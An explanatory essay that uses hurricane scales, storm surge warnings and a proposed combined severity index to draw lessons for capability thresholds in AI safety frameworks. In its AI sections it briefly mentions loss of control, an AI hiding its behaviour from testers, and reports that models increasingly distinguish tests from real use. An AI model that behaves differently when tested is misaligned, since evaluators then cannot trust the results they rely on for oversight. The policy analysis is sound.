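# Lessons from single-number hazard scales for AI capability triggers

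## Why one number is used to trigger action, and what it can hide

A headline scale is a single number or category that stands for a whole hazard or condition in public and official use. The Saffir-Simpson scale, one of the best known, sorts hurricanes into five categories by sustained wind speed. Hurricane Camille struck the Mississippi coast in August 1969 as a category 5, the highest, with winds of about 175 miles per hour. Hurricane Katrina followed a similar track in August 2005 and came ashore as a category 3, with winds of about 125 miles per hour. *One of Four*, Senesac's short history for the US National Weather Service, gives 256 deaths from Camille. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, the National Hurricane Center's official account by Knabb, Rhome and Brown, gives 1,392 deaths from Katrina. Earlier versions gave more than 1,800.

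Much of the difference comes from size. Camille's hurricane-force winds reached 60 miles from its center, and Katrina's reached twice as far. A wider storm drives more water ashore, and Katrina drove four times as much as Camille, according to Eos (2015), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Their peak storm surges (the rise of the sea that a storm pushes onto land) were fairly close, about 25 feet for Camille and 28 for Katrina, but Katrina's covered a much longer stretch of coast. Although most of New Orleans probably had only category 1 or 2 winds, about 80 percent of the city flooded.

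The two death tolls don't measure the same thing, though. Knabb and colleagues class 520 of Katrina's deaths as direct and 565 as indirect, and leave 307 undetermined. Heart and circulatory conditions caused more than half of the indirect deaths. Senesac attributes all of Camille's deaths to rain, wind and surge, so a like-for-like ratio may be nearer two or three to one than five to one. New Orleans also flooded because levees and floodwalls failed, a few of them before the water had reached the top, and no measure of a storm accounts for their condition. Floods in Virginia caused 113 of Camille's 256 deaths, and by the time the storm reached the state it was a tropical depression, too weak to have a category.

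The number 3 probably didn't mislead many people, either. Katrina had been a category 5 the day before landfall, and that morning forecasters still put its winds at 120 knots, which is category 4. Only later analysis lowered the figure to 110 knots, just under the boundary. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment Hurricane Katrina* (2006) found that hurricane watches and warnings had gone out eight hours earlier than average and that nearly 80 percent of people had evacuated. Some of those who stayed were comparing Katrina with Camille instead of going by its category. In Keesler Air Force Base's *Surviving Katrina eight years later*, a resident named Cowley recalls that people on that coast judged by Camille, whose water had never reached Cowley's house. A musician in Bay St. Louis told the Jackson Free Press that he hadn't left for Camille and figured this would be no different.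 The pair of storms is therefore good evidence that wind speed is a poor way to rank hurricanes by the harm they do, but much weaker evidence that the category itself caused deaths in 2005.

### What people want from one number

Suppose a town decides to evacuate whenever a forecast reaches category 3. Category 3 on the headline scale is then a trigger, meaning a measured value, fixed in advance, at which an agreed action must follow. The town could also consult a forecast of water height as a supplementary indicator, which is a separate measure added beside a headline scale to show something the scale leaves out. Or it could merge wind, size and water into a composite index, which is one number computed from several measures by a fixed formula. Either way, someone has to choose a combination rule, the formula or rule that turns several measures into one number or one decision. With two forecasts,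 for example, the town might evacuate if either is bad, only if both are, or if their average is, and these rules can lead it to evacuate on different days.

The simplest reason to prefer a single number is that people can understand it quickly. The hurricane specialist Chris Davis told Eos that data on a storm's size and speed were already public, but useless to most people unless they knew where to look and how to read them. Any replacement for the five hurricane categories would have to be as easy to understand.

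A single number is also easy to commit to early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, argues for early commitment in AI because defenses against the worst misuse may take a long time and a lot of money to prepare, and because safety decisions become ad hoc without limits agreed beforehand.

A fixed limit also helps hold a company to what it agreed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company has strong incentives to find, in hindsight, that whatever risk it measured was acceptable. Setting the limit in advance makes that harder and ties the result of a test to a decision. Other industries do this too. US aviation rules, for example, hold that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion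 per flight-hour. But the paper also notes that such a limit gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The company's bias can then affect the measurement instead of the decision.

How much harm an omission does depends on how people use the number. A number can describe a thing, rank it against others, or trigger an action. Someone who hears "category 3" as a description of a hurricane can still ask about flooding. A ranking does more harm because it puts Camille above Katrina, which can lead people to prepare for the wrong storm, though anyone who doubts the ranking can still check what it leaves out. A trigger is useful because nobody reopens the question once the number is in, but this also means that whatever the number leaves out can't affect the decision later.

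Triggers also make small differences matter. Lakshmi Kantha, a scientist at the University of Colorado, complained to Eos that a few miles per hour can move a storm by a whole category without changing how much harm it can do. Analysts lowered their estimate of Katrina's wind speed at landfall by ten knots, which changed nothing about the flood. But a rule to act at category 4 would have been triggered by the original estimate and not by the corrected one.

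### If-then commitments for AI

Developers of the most capable AI models face this choice now. A single general-purpose model may write software, answer biology questions and operate a computer by itself for hours. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, and a developer can learn how dangerous only by testing each new model. Many developers have therefore adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two from an earlier policy of Anthropic, a leading developer. A model would cross the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

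*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, spells out the "if-then" promise behind such a threshold. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing the model, or even building it, if necessary. For example, if a model can walk a novice through the construction of a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get such help from it. To keep the promise, a developer has to name the capability, build tests that would detect it, work out the safeguards before they are needed, and run the tests often enough that the model doesn't cross the threshold unnoticed between them.

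Karnofsky would save these commitments for hard cases. If an easy fix exists, the developer should apply it. A capability deserves a tripwire (Karnofsky's word for the X in the formula) when the safeguards are difficult and the possible damage is very large, meaning a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. With a bar this high, responding to an AI trigger is supposed to demand a lot from the developer.

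Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Most such efforts are still voluntary. There was no common set of thresholds at the start of 2026 (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds still differed so much that outsiders had trouble comparing them or checking whether a model had crossed one.

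Besides misuse, developers worry about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Koessler and colleagues (2024) called this a more speculative concern than misuse. It is also harder to tie to any one ability. A threshold for weapons can refer to the known steps of making one, but a system that escaped control would presumably need several abilities together, such as making long plans, breaking into other computers and hiding its behavior from testers. Developers have no long record of past cases to help them judge which of these matters most. The ability to automate AI research is one possible warning sign. Anterola and colleagues treat it separately from misuse because it isn't tied to a particular path to harm but could make several dangers worse, including loss of control.

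Even for misuse, a single trigger is doubtful because AI abilities are uneven. A capability profile is a set of scores showing how well an AI system does in each of several areas. In people such scores tend to rise together, so an examiner can infer something about a candidate's other abilities from one good test. AI systems have jagged profiles, with highs and lows that differ markedly from the human pattern. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that, as of February 2026, answered expert-level questions in science and mathematics yet struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A low score in one area is therefore poor evidence that such a system is harmless in another, and a high score is poor evidence that it can complete a dangerous task.

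Averaging a system's scores on the steps of an attack can badly misstate how likely the attack is to succeed. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Getting into the network is different because an attacker can either trick an employee with a fake message or exploit a software flaw, and one success is enough. Suppose a system succeeds at one step 90 percent of the time and at another, independent step 10 percent of the time. An attack that needs both steps works 9 percent of the time, while an attack that can succeed through either one works 91 percent of the time. The average of the two scores is 50 percent, which is 41 points too high in the first case and 41 points too low in the second.

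### What a threshold can measure, and how it can fail

A threshold can refer to compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training a model, such as the 10^25 arithmetic operations above which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". A capability threshold is a level of ability the model shows in tests. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe harm would be.

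Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, and risk is closer still, but each is harder to measure than the last. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many extra attacks a model will cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look, capability as the main trigger, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. This seems sensible, but it leaves a known gap. How much harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared, and a test of the model measures neither, just as Katrina's wind speed didn't measure the strength of New Orleans's floodwalls.

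A trigger can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum observes that compute thresholds can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models whose abilities are benign. False alarms do harm when the agreed response is to delay a useful product or spend heavily on security. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, since acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable.

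Even when a threshold is well chosen, tests can raise false alarms or miss dangers. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that most tests then in use were far easier than the dangerous act they stood for. For example, answering questions about biological weapons is much easier than guiding an amateur to build one. A model that fails the easy test is clearly far from the threshold, but a model that passes could be well below it or past it, and more models pass as they improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests might also miss a dangerous ability that shows up only after release.

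Moving the trigger level reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A town that evacuates at category 2 rather than a higher category will miss fewer floods, but it will also evacuate for more storms that don't cause flooding. To reduce both errors, it has to measure something closer to the danger, which for a coastal town is the height of the water.

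## Hurricane categories and the missing storm surge

From 1975 until 2010, every category of the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale included a storm surge height, although critics often describe the scale as a wind scale whose makers forgot about surge. The National Weather Service removed the heights because they were so often wrong.

Herbert Saffir, a structural engineer in Florida, devised the first version of the scale in 1969. The United Nations had hired him to study how well buildings stand up to wind, and his scale paired five ranges of wind speed with five levels of structural damage. Robert Simpson, the director of the National Hurricane Center, was unhappy at having no good way to tell people how dangerous a storm like Camille was, according to Doggett and Butke, writing for the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR Worldwide. In the early 1970s, Simpson added a surge height to each of Saffir's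 five steps. When the scale came into full operational use in 1975, each category also had a range of central pressure.

Forecasters used pressure as a proxy for wind. The pressure at a storm's center falls as the storm strengthens, and in the 1970s it was much easier to measure than the wind, the Center's Chris Landsea told Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. Aircraft can now measure the wind directly.

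A hurricane's category depends on its highest one-minute average wind speed, ten meters above the surface. The table below lists today's wind ranges with the old scale's surge and pressure figures, which come from the National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale*. The wind limits of category 4 have each moved by one mile per hour since the old scale.

| Category | Sustained wind today (mph) | Surge, old scale (feet) | Central pressure, old scale (millibars) |
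|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 4–5 | above 979 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 6–8 | 965–979 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 9–12 | 945–964 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 13–18 | 920–944 |
| 5 | 157 or more | above 18 | below 920 |

A storm could match different rows in different columns, in which case its wind decided the category. A forecaster who called a storm a category 4 was therefore also predicting, in effect, a surge of 13 to 18 feet. The scale's surge figure was right for Camille, which had category 5 winds and a surge of about 25 feet.

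### Why the category predicted surge so badly

NOAA (2010), the federal agency that runs the Weather Service, explained the removal with two storms whose surge didn't match their categories. Hurricane Charley struck southwest Florida in 2004 as a category 4 and brought 6 to 7 feet of surge. Hurricane Ike came ashore on the upper Texas coast in 2008 as a category 2 and brought 15 to 20. Under the old table, Charley should have brought about twice as much surge as Ike, but it brought less than half as much. Even a category 3 rating would have implied only 9 to 12 feet for Ike, whose winds of 110 miles per hour were just short of that category.

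Size explains some of this, because Ike was very large and Charley was compact. Colorado State University's *Should Hurricane Katrina have been a Cat 5 at landfall?* points out that a storm that spreads out can lose peak wind speed and still drive a devastating surge ashore. Forecasters may then downgrade the storm even though the danger from water has barely changed, as happened with Katrina.

If size were the whole problem, a second number for size might have solved it. But surge also depends on the coast, and the National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Scales and Storm Surge Forecasting* shows how much with a thought experiment. Ike brought about 20 feet of water to Texas. Had it struck Palm Beach, Florida, the Center estimates, it would have brought only 8. (Landsea gave Claims Journal the same figure for Daytona Beach, farther up the Atlantic coast.)

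Wind drags surface water toward the land. Off southeastern Florida, the sea is deep enough that much of this water can flow back out underneath, but off Texas the sea is shallow and the water piles up against the shore. Landsea compared the Texas coast to a plate of water with a fan beside it, and the Florida coast to a bowl. The fan pushes the water off the plate, but the water in the bowl swirls around.

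The storm is the same in both cases, so a scale that describes only the storm would give it the same rating in Texas and Palm Beach even though the surge differs. Including the storm's size wouldn't change this. Many commenters on the draft of the new scale asked for a separate surge scale, and the Center declined for this reason. It has also rejected proposals to merge wind, surge and rain into one category. A test of an AI model alone has a similar limit, because it can't show what tools and access people will give the model.

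The National Weather Service announced the change on February 17, 2010, in *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010). The revised scale kept the five wind ranges but dropped the surge heights, pressure ranges and flooding statements. Landsea told Claims Journal that pressure had been dropped about a decade earlier, so forecasters may have stopped using it long before it was removed from the published table. Wind engineers also rewrote the damage descriptions, adding, for example, broken windows in coastal high-rises.

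The stated aim was to reduce confusion, and a post on the American Meteorological Society's blog also says the public was confused when surges and pressures didn't match the winds. But dropping the heights made the scale less informative, because "category 2" gave people a bad estimate of the surge in 2008 and now gives them none. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* warns that hurricanes of every category can produce deadly surge and floods, which is true but can't help anyone on a particular street decide whether to leave.

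### What kills people in hurricanes

The Center had good reason to worry about surge. In 2010 it reported that surge had killed more people in US hurricanes since 1900 than wind, tornadoes and freshwater flooding combined. Of the deaths that storms caused directly from 1963 to 2012, 49 percent came from surge, 27 percent from flooding by rain and 8 percent from wind, according to Brennan, Brown and Pope in *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence*.

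The order was different from 2013 to 2022, when rain caused 57 percent of direct deaths, surf and rip currents 15 percent, wind 12 percent and surge 11 percent. Surf deaths often happen one or two at a time, on beaches hundreds of miles from the hurricane, where the storm's category means very little.

Ten years is a short time for judging how deadly surge is, though, because a few storms cause most of the deaths. Hurricane Ian's surge drowned 41 people in Florida in 2022. According to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, they were among only 50 people killed by surge since 2013. Without Ian, surge would have caused only 2 or 3 percent of direct deaths in that decade. A second storm like it would have pushed the share to nearly 20 percent.

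Deaths from rain are more evenly spread across storms. Flooding from Hurricane Harvey killed 65 people in Texas in 2017, the most of any storm that decade, but Lowry notes that this was only a quarter of the decade's deaths from rain. Weak or weakening storms can bring a lot of rain. Hurricane Florence had weakened from category 4 to category 1 by the time it reached North Carolina in September 2018, but it then moved so slowly that parts of the state got more than 30 inches.

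Muller, Idzik and colleagues (2026) use a longer record in *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*. They attribute 36 percent of direct deaths from 1963 to 2024 to freshwater flooding and 33 percent to surge. About 10 percent of storms caused more than one death by freshwater flooding, and only 3 percent caused more than one by surge. Their figure for surge is far below the older 49 percent, even though the two periods mostly overlap. Adding twelve years in which few people died in surge would lower it somewhat. Another likely reason is that the Center has since lowered its count of Katrina's deaths, many of which the older studies would have attributed to surge.

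All these shares leave out many deaths. The figures from Brennan, Pope and Brown exclude Hurricane Maria's deaths in Puerto Rico, for which nobody had recorded specific causes. Their conference poster, *Recent Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Fatalities*, puts those deaths at nearly 3,000 and cautions that causes of death are sometimes ambiguous. Over the ten years to 2022, indirect deaths were nearly as common as direct ones. Traffic accidents caused 16 percent of the indirect deaths, accidents during preparation or cleanup 15 percent, and carbon monoxide 12 percent. In the 2020 season, fumes from badly placed generators killed more people than storm surge did.

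Economists have produced a much larger estimate by comparing each state's death rates before and after storms. ICPSR's *Uncovering the long-term mortality risk from hurricanes and tropical storms* reports Young and Hsiang's estimate that the average storm causes 7,000 to 11,000 extra deaths over the following 15 years, whereas official counts average 24 direct deaths. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed death rate without the storm. Young and Hsiang attribute most of these deaths to lasting economic and health effects, which evacuation could not prevent.

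The category still has some value as a sign of danger. Harvey and Ian, which caused the most direct deaths of the decade, both made landfall as category 4. Three quarters of the indirect deaths followed landfalls of category 3 or higher, which often leave large areas without power for a long time. Wind speed can correlate with deaths without being their main direct cause. But a category 4 rating doesn't show whether the danger is storm surge, as on Florida's coast during Ian, or rain, as in Texas during Harvey, and the safe place to go may depend on which it is.

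### Whether people evacuate by category

Much of the criticism of the scale assumes that residents use the category to decide whether to leave. The old scale encouraged this because its descriptions of damage included evacuation advice. For category 2, it advised evacuating some shoreline homes and low-lying areas. It said a "massive evacuation" might be needed as far as six miles inland for category 4 and ten miles for category 5. This made the category almost a trigger. During Ike, it would have led to the wrong action, because the category 2 storm was bringing the surge of a category 4 or 5.

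There is much less evidence about what residents did. The National Park Service suggests that people in Texas may have stayed because they saw Ike weaken to category 2, and blames that decision for 112 deaths. But this is a guess, because the Park Service cites no survey. It also doesn't say how many of the 112 had chosen to stay or how many drowned. People also stay because they have no car, because nobody ordered them to go, or because they came through an earlier storm unharmed. To show that the category made the difference, a survey would have to separate it from these other reasons.

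The National Hurricane Center evidently worries that a storm's category can mislead people. In a September 2012 statement, forecasters urged people to obey evacuation orders "regardless of the category or strength" of a storm. This advice is sensible even if the category misleads only a few people.

Officials can use a better measure than the category when they have one. Hurricane Sandy reached the northeastern coast in October 2012 with peak winds no higher than category 1, but its tropical-storm winds stretched over more than 900 miles. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* (Casey-Lockyer, Heick and colleagues, 2013) describes how officials ordered evacuations the day before landfall because of surge predictions. In New York City the order covered Zone A, the coastal area at risk of flooding from any hurricane. Drowning was still the most common cause of the 117 deaths in its analysis,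 and even an order based on the right measurement can't protect people who don't or can't follow it.

### Forecasting the water directly

After removing storm surge from the scale, the Center began forecasting it separately. Jamie Rhome, then in the Center's storm surge unit, told Eos in 2015 that the team was "effectively de-emphasizing" the Saffir-Simpson scale and communicating each hazard in its own way. The Center kept the category and added other indicators to supplement it.

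In 2009, before it removed storm surge from the hurricane categories, the National Hurricane Center began issuing probabilistic surge forecasts, which gave the chance that the water would reach each of a series of heights from 2 to 25 feet. That year forecasters also began to express surge as height above the ground, so that residents could tell how deep the water might be at their homes. The Center added maps of possible flooding in 2014 and a surge watch and warning in 2017.

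The maps are based on a computer model that accounts for forecast error. The model starts from the official forecast and generates many variants of the storm, changing where it comes ashore and its speed, strength and size by about as much as past forecasts have been off. For each variant, it calculates how high the water would rise at each location, given the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast. The National Hurricane Center then maps the height that the water has a 10 percent chance of exceeding at each location.

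Suppose the model produces 1,000 equally likely storms, and 100 of them put more than six feet of water on a street. The map then shows six feet there, even if most of the 1,000 leave the street dry. The Center describes this as a reasonable worst case for any individual location. The map doesn't depict a single storm, because the storms that flood one town worst may largely miss the next.

Choosing 10 percent also means accepting many false alarms. If the forecasts are accurate, the water will stay at or below the mapped height nine times in ten, and people who leave will often come home to a dry house. But the Center chose this level openly, whereas the old scale's surge figures came with no probability, so nobody could tell how likely the water was to exceed them.

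The watch and the warning make the forecast more like a trigger. Forecasters issue a surge watch when life-threatening flooding from the sea is possible, generally within 48 hours, and a surge warning when there is a danger of it, generally within 36. According to the National Weather Service's *Expansion of Storm Surge Watch and Warning, Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2026), a warning also sends an alert to mobile phones. Forecasters can issue either one for a tropical storm, which is weaker than a hurricane, or for a post-tropical cyclone, which Sandy technically became shortly before landfall.

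Forecasters can issue a surge warning for places with no hurricane warning. Surge can threaten places outside the area of dangerous wind, which Bill Read, then the Center's director, gave in 2010 as a reason for separate surge warnings. Residents now have to watch for either warning, so they should act on one serious hazard even if the others are mild. The drawback is that they have more to keep track of than a number from 1 to 5.

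### Whether the warnings have helped

Surge's share of deaths fell after 2012, which is the best sign that the surge warnings might have helped. The decade still had dangerous storms. Of its 21 hurricane landfalls, 18 came in 2017 or later, when the surge warning was available for most or all of the season, including all eight landfalls of category 3 or higher. Only Ian caused many surge deaths.

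But surge's share of deaths would also fall if surge killed as many people as ever and rain killed more. Because surge deaths are so concentrated, even a decade with several strong storms could have few of them by luck, depending on where the storms landed and how many people lived there. Other things changed too, such as the quality of forecasts and the attention officials gave to surge after Katrina. Ian's surge killed 41 people five years after the warning was introduced, and nobody knows how many would have died without the warning.

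Brennan and colleagues say that outreach, education and warnings together undoubtedly save lives, but they don't claim to have measured the effect. They are more cautious about the carbon monoxide graphics that the Weather Service produced after the generator deaths of 2020. Ian later caused no such deaths in Florida despite widespread power failures. They call this encouraging but say the effect of the messages is hard to determine. Claims about the surge warning's effect deserve the same caution. A good test would compare how many people left before and after 2017 in places with similar surge forecasts, allowing for differences in evacuation orders.

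According to a PreventionWeb summary of *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, however, overall deaths haven't significantly decreased over time, and people often underestimate inland flooding. The surge warning can't do much about that. The Center introduced it to warn of what had historically been the deadliest hazard, and in 2015 Rhome still told Eos that surge was killing the largest number of people in hurricanes. Since 2013, rain has killed several times as many people as surge. The long record of deaths was a reasonable guide to what was missing from the scale, but a few very bad storms dominated that record.

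Forecasters have changed what they emphasize because of the newer data. Brennan and colleagues report that the Weather Service and the Center now say more about rain, through flood warnings and an excessive rainfall forecast, and have made new graphics about rip currents. In 2025 the Center added a national map of rip current risk, which it publishes whenever a tropical system is active.

### The 2026 season

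The category still depends on wind alone, but coverage of the other hazards has kept growing. Around June 1, 2026, the Weather Service extended the surge watches, warnings and maps to Hawaii. They had previously covered only the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The Center's best-known graphic, the cone that shows where a storm's center will probably go, now includes inland wind warnings as well as coastal ones. The Center added the inland warnings after two seasons of trials in which users strongly supported the change.

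The 2026 hurricane season was very quiet in the Atlantic but busy in Hawaii, which spent a record 228 hours under tropical watches or warnings, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic and one hurricane, Isaias, whose winds peaked at 120 miles per hour. Isaias had weakened to category 2 when it came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9. One landfall can't settle whether the surge warnings work, and the early reports of deaths don't point to surge in particular. FireRescue1's *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) attributes two of the first four deaths to falling trees. By then forecasters had issued flash flood warnings as far inland as the Tennessee Valley.

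## Should hurricane hazards be merged into one better number?

The National Hurricane Center gave storm surge its own warning and left the category to measure wind. Some researchers think changing the category would have been better, because people who still decide by that number may miss a separate surge warning. Jennifer Collins, a hurricane researcher at the University of South Florida, makes this case in Live Science's *'Now is the time'*. When people hear that a storm is only a category 1, she says, too often "no alarm bells go off". She and several colleagues want a composite index that would include wind, surge and rain in the category. The Center prefers to keep the hazards separate and add supplementary indicators.

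### How the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale works

Bloemendaal, de Moel, Collins and three colleagues (2021) proposed the index, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, in *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones*. They wanted a scale that covered wind, surge and rain, that forecasters could calculate before landfall, and that kept the familiar whole numbers. Of the nine existing methods they compared, only one covered all three hazards, and forecasters could calculate it only after landfall.

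The first step is to give each hazard its own category from 1 to 5, or 0 if it is too mild to count. The table shows where each category begins. The surge and rain figures are converted from the metric ones in *Weathering the Storm* (2021), Bloemendaal's doctoral thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter.

| Category | Wind from (mph) | Surge from (feet) | Total rain from (inches) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
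| 1 | 74 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 96 | 5.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 111 | 7.7 | 17 | 9 |
| 4 | 130 | 10.3 | 23 | 20 |
| 5 | 157 | 13.1 | 30 | 40 |

The wind limits are the existing ones. Engineers had studied how wind damage grows from one category to the next, but nobody had done the same for surge or rain. The designers therefore set the top and bottom limits for those two hazards by looking at past storms and rainfall definitions, and spaced the limits in between evenly. They describe such choices as "inherently subjective".

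Three rules then produce the overall category:

- It is never lower than the highest of the three hazard categories.
- If two hazards tie at category 3 or above and the remaining one is lower, the overall category is one higher than the tied pair.
- A storm is a category 6 if at least two hazards are category 5, or if two are category 4 and the other is category 5.

Hurricane Rita, which struck Louisiana in 2005, scored 3 for wind, 5 for surge and 1 for rain. Its highest score is 5 and no two scores are equal, so it is a category 5. Hurricane Wilma, at Cozumel in Mexico the same year, scored 4 for wind and 5 for both surge and rain, and the two 5s make it a category 6.

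Rita also shows why the designers didn't simply take an average. An average allows compensation, which means that a high value on one measure offsets a low value on another. Rita's three ratings average 3, the same as its wind category, so the deadly surge would have disappeared from the number again. Under the severity scale, light rain can't cancel a high surge. (A developer could treat an AI model's test scores the same way and act on the highest.)

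To make the rules easy to program, the designers convert each hazard category into the points in the last column and add them up. A total of 80 or more gives category 6, 40 gives category 5, 18 gives category 4 and 9 gives category 3. Rita gets 9 + 40 + 0.5 = 49.5 points, and Wilma gets 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The points rise steeply so that several mild hazards can't add up to a severe one. If forecasters added the categories themselves, a storm rated 2 on all three hazards would total 6 and outrank a storm rated 5 for surge and nothing else.

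Press reports have blurred how the overall category is calculated. *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026), from the Baton Rouge television station WBRZ, describes adding a value for each hazard to get the category. The points are added, but the report doesn't mention the conversion to points, so most readers will probably think, wrongly, that the 1-to-5 ratings are added. The Weather Network's *Study urges forecasters to adopt new hurricane intensity scale* wrongly describes the overall category as just the highest of the three ratings, which would make Wilma a 5.

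### More storms at the top of the scale

Bloemendaal and colleagues applied the scale to 90 landfalls in the North Atlantic region between 1996 and 2018. The category stayed the same for 27 of them, rose by one or two steps for 55, and rose by three or more for eight. No storm's category could fall, because wind alone guarantees it at least its old category. Of the 20 costliest US storms in the period, 16 rated category 3 or higher, including nine of the ten costliest. Bloemendaal and colleagues take this as a sign that the scale reflects a storm's potential for harm. The evidence would be stronger if they had also shown how many less costly storms moved up, since a scale that can only raise ratings will raise some of the costly storms even if it can't distinguish them from the rest.

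The combined scale also gives more storms high ratings. Fourteen storms reached category 5 or 6, and only two of them, Irma and Michael, had category 5 winds where they were most severe. The Weather Network warns that more high ratings could have a crying-wolf effect. A resident who evacuates for a category 5 storm and returns to a dry house may not evacuate for the next one.

The designers address this by rating places instead of whole storms. Hurricane Harvey had only tropical-storm winds across most of the area it affected in 2017, but its rain would have made it a category 5 around Houston and Port Arthur and a lower category farther out. Without local ratings, Hurricane Sandy rises only from category 1 to 2 when judged by conditions within 100 kilometers of where its center came ashore. New York City, about 150 kilometers away, had a surge of more than four meters, which is a category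 5.

Local ratings also avoid the mismatch that led the Center to drop surge from the categories in 2010, because the new scale uses the surge that a computer model forecasts for a particular coast. Ike's 20 feet of water in Texas rates a 5 for surge, and the 8 feet that the Center estimated for the same storm at Palm Beach would rate a 3. But the forecast has to be good, because a shift in the storm's track could change a town's rating by several steps.

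The scale also treats the hazards as separate, though they may make each other worse. A high surge can stop rivers from draining into the sea, so rain that would otherwise do little harm builds up inland. Bloemendaal and colleagues acknowledge this and say forecasters would need to link their sea and river models before the scale could include it.

### The Hurricane Center's objection

The National Hurricane Center argued against combined scales in September 2012, well before this one existed. Wind, surge, rain and tornadoes each call for a different response, and which of them matters most varies by storm and place. The Center wrote that combined scales "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them", and they also don't help people decide what to do.

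The severity scale rates both Tropical Storm Allison, which soaked Texas in 2001, and Hurricane Irma, when it struck Cuba in 2017, as category 5. Allison scored 0 for wind, 1 for surge and 5 for rain, while Irma scored 5 for wind, 4 for surge and 1 for rain. A family facing Irma needed to get away from the shore and into a building that could withstand the wind. For a family facing Allison, the danger was mainly in low-lying streets that might be many miles inland. Neither family could learn from the overall category which of these dangers it faced.

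The designers partly accept this. They suggest that forecasters could also announce the hazard categories, such as by calling Hurricane Florence a category 4 for surge and a category 5 for rain, though they would decide case by case. FOX Weather reports in *Researcher proposes new hurricane scale to better communicate storm risks* that advocates think the scale could complement the Center's products without replacing them. According to WBRZ, the designers defend having an overall number as well by arguing that people are used to a scale, so forecasters should modify the one they have. Collins told Live Science that many people use that number, and not just the details of the hazard, to decide whether to evacuate.

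This reply is reasonable if people won't look at anything else. But the two sides are closer than they first appear, since both would tell the public about each hazard separately. They disagree about whether adding an overall number would help.

### Testing the new scale on 4,000 people

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, compared the two scales directly. A journal accepted their plan in mid-October 2024, before they collected the data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. Around the end of that month, 4,000 residents of coastal states from Texas to Maine completed the online survey.

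Each participant read warnings about ten invented hurricanes approaching a "Home City". Every warning gave the expected wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half the participants also saw the storm's Saffir-Simpson category, while the others saw its category on the new scale and a separate category for each hazard. After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to leave, and ticked the precautions they would take at home. Some participants also saw a map, which made no significant difference to whether they intended to leave.

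| Measure | Saffir-Simpson | New scale | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard identified (of 10 storms) | 1.3 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Intent to evacuate, four storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Intent to evacuate, two storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 | No, expected no difference |
| Use of sandbags, four storms rated at least two categories higher | 3.16 | 3.24 | Direction only |

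People using the new scale were much better at naming the main hazard than the Saffir-Simpson group, but both groups scored poorly. Wind was the main hazard in two of the ten storms, so answering "wind" every time would have scored 2, more than the Saffir-Simpson group's average. Scores were low partly because the researchers accepted only one answer even where two hazards were equally severe. With looser marking, the average across both groups doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the group using the new scale still scored higher. Many people in that group got all ten right, while a surprising number in both groups got none or one.

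The new scale raised evacuation intent by about 0.2 points for the storms whose water hazards Saffir-Simpson leaves out, as its designers had predicted. It also lowered intent by about 0.4 points for the two storms that have the same category on both scales, which they hadn't predicted. Mol and colleagues suggest that people who see only "8 feet" of surge may imagine something terrible, whereas people who see that it is a category 2 relax. The lower intent would be an improvement if the Saffir-Simpson group was overreacting, but the experiment didn't define when people should evacuate, so it can't show which group was right.

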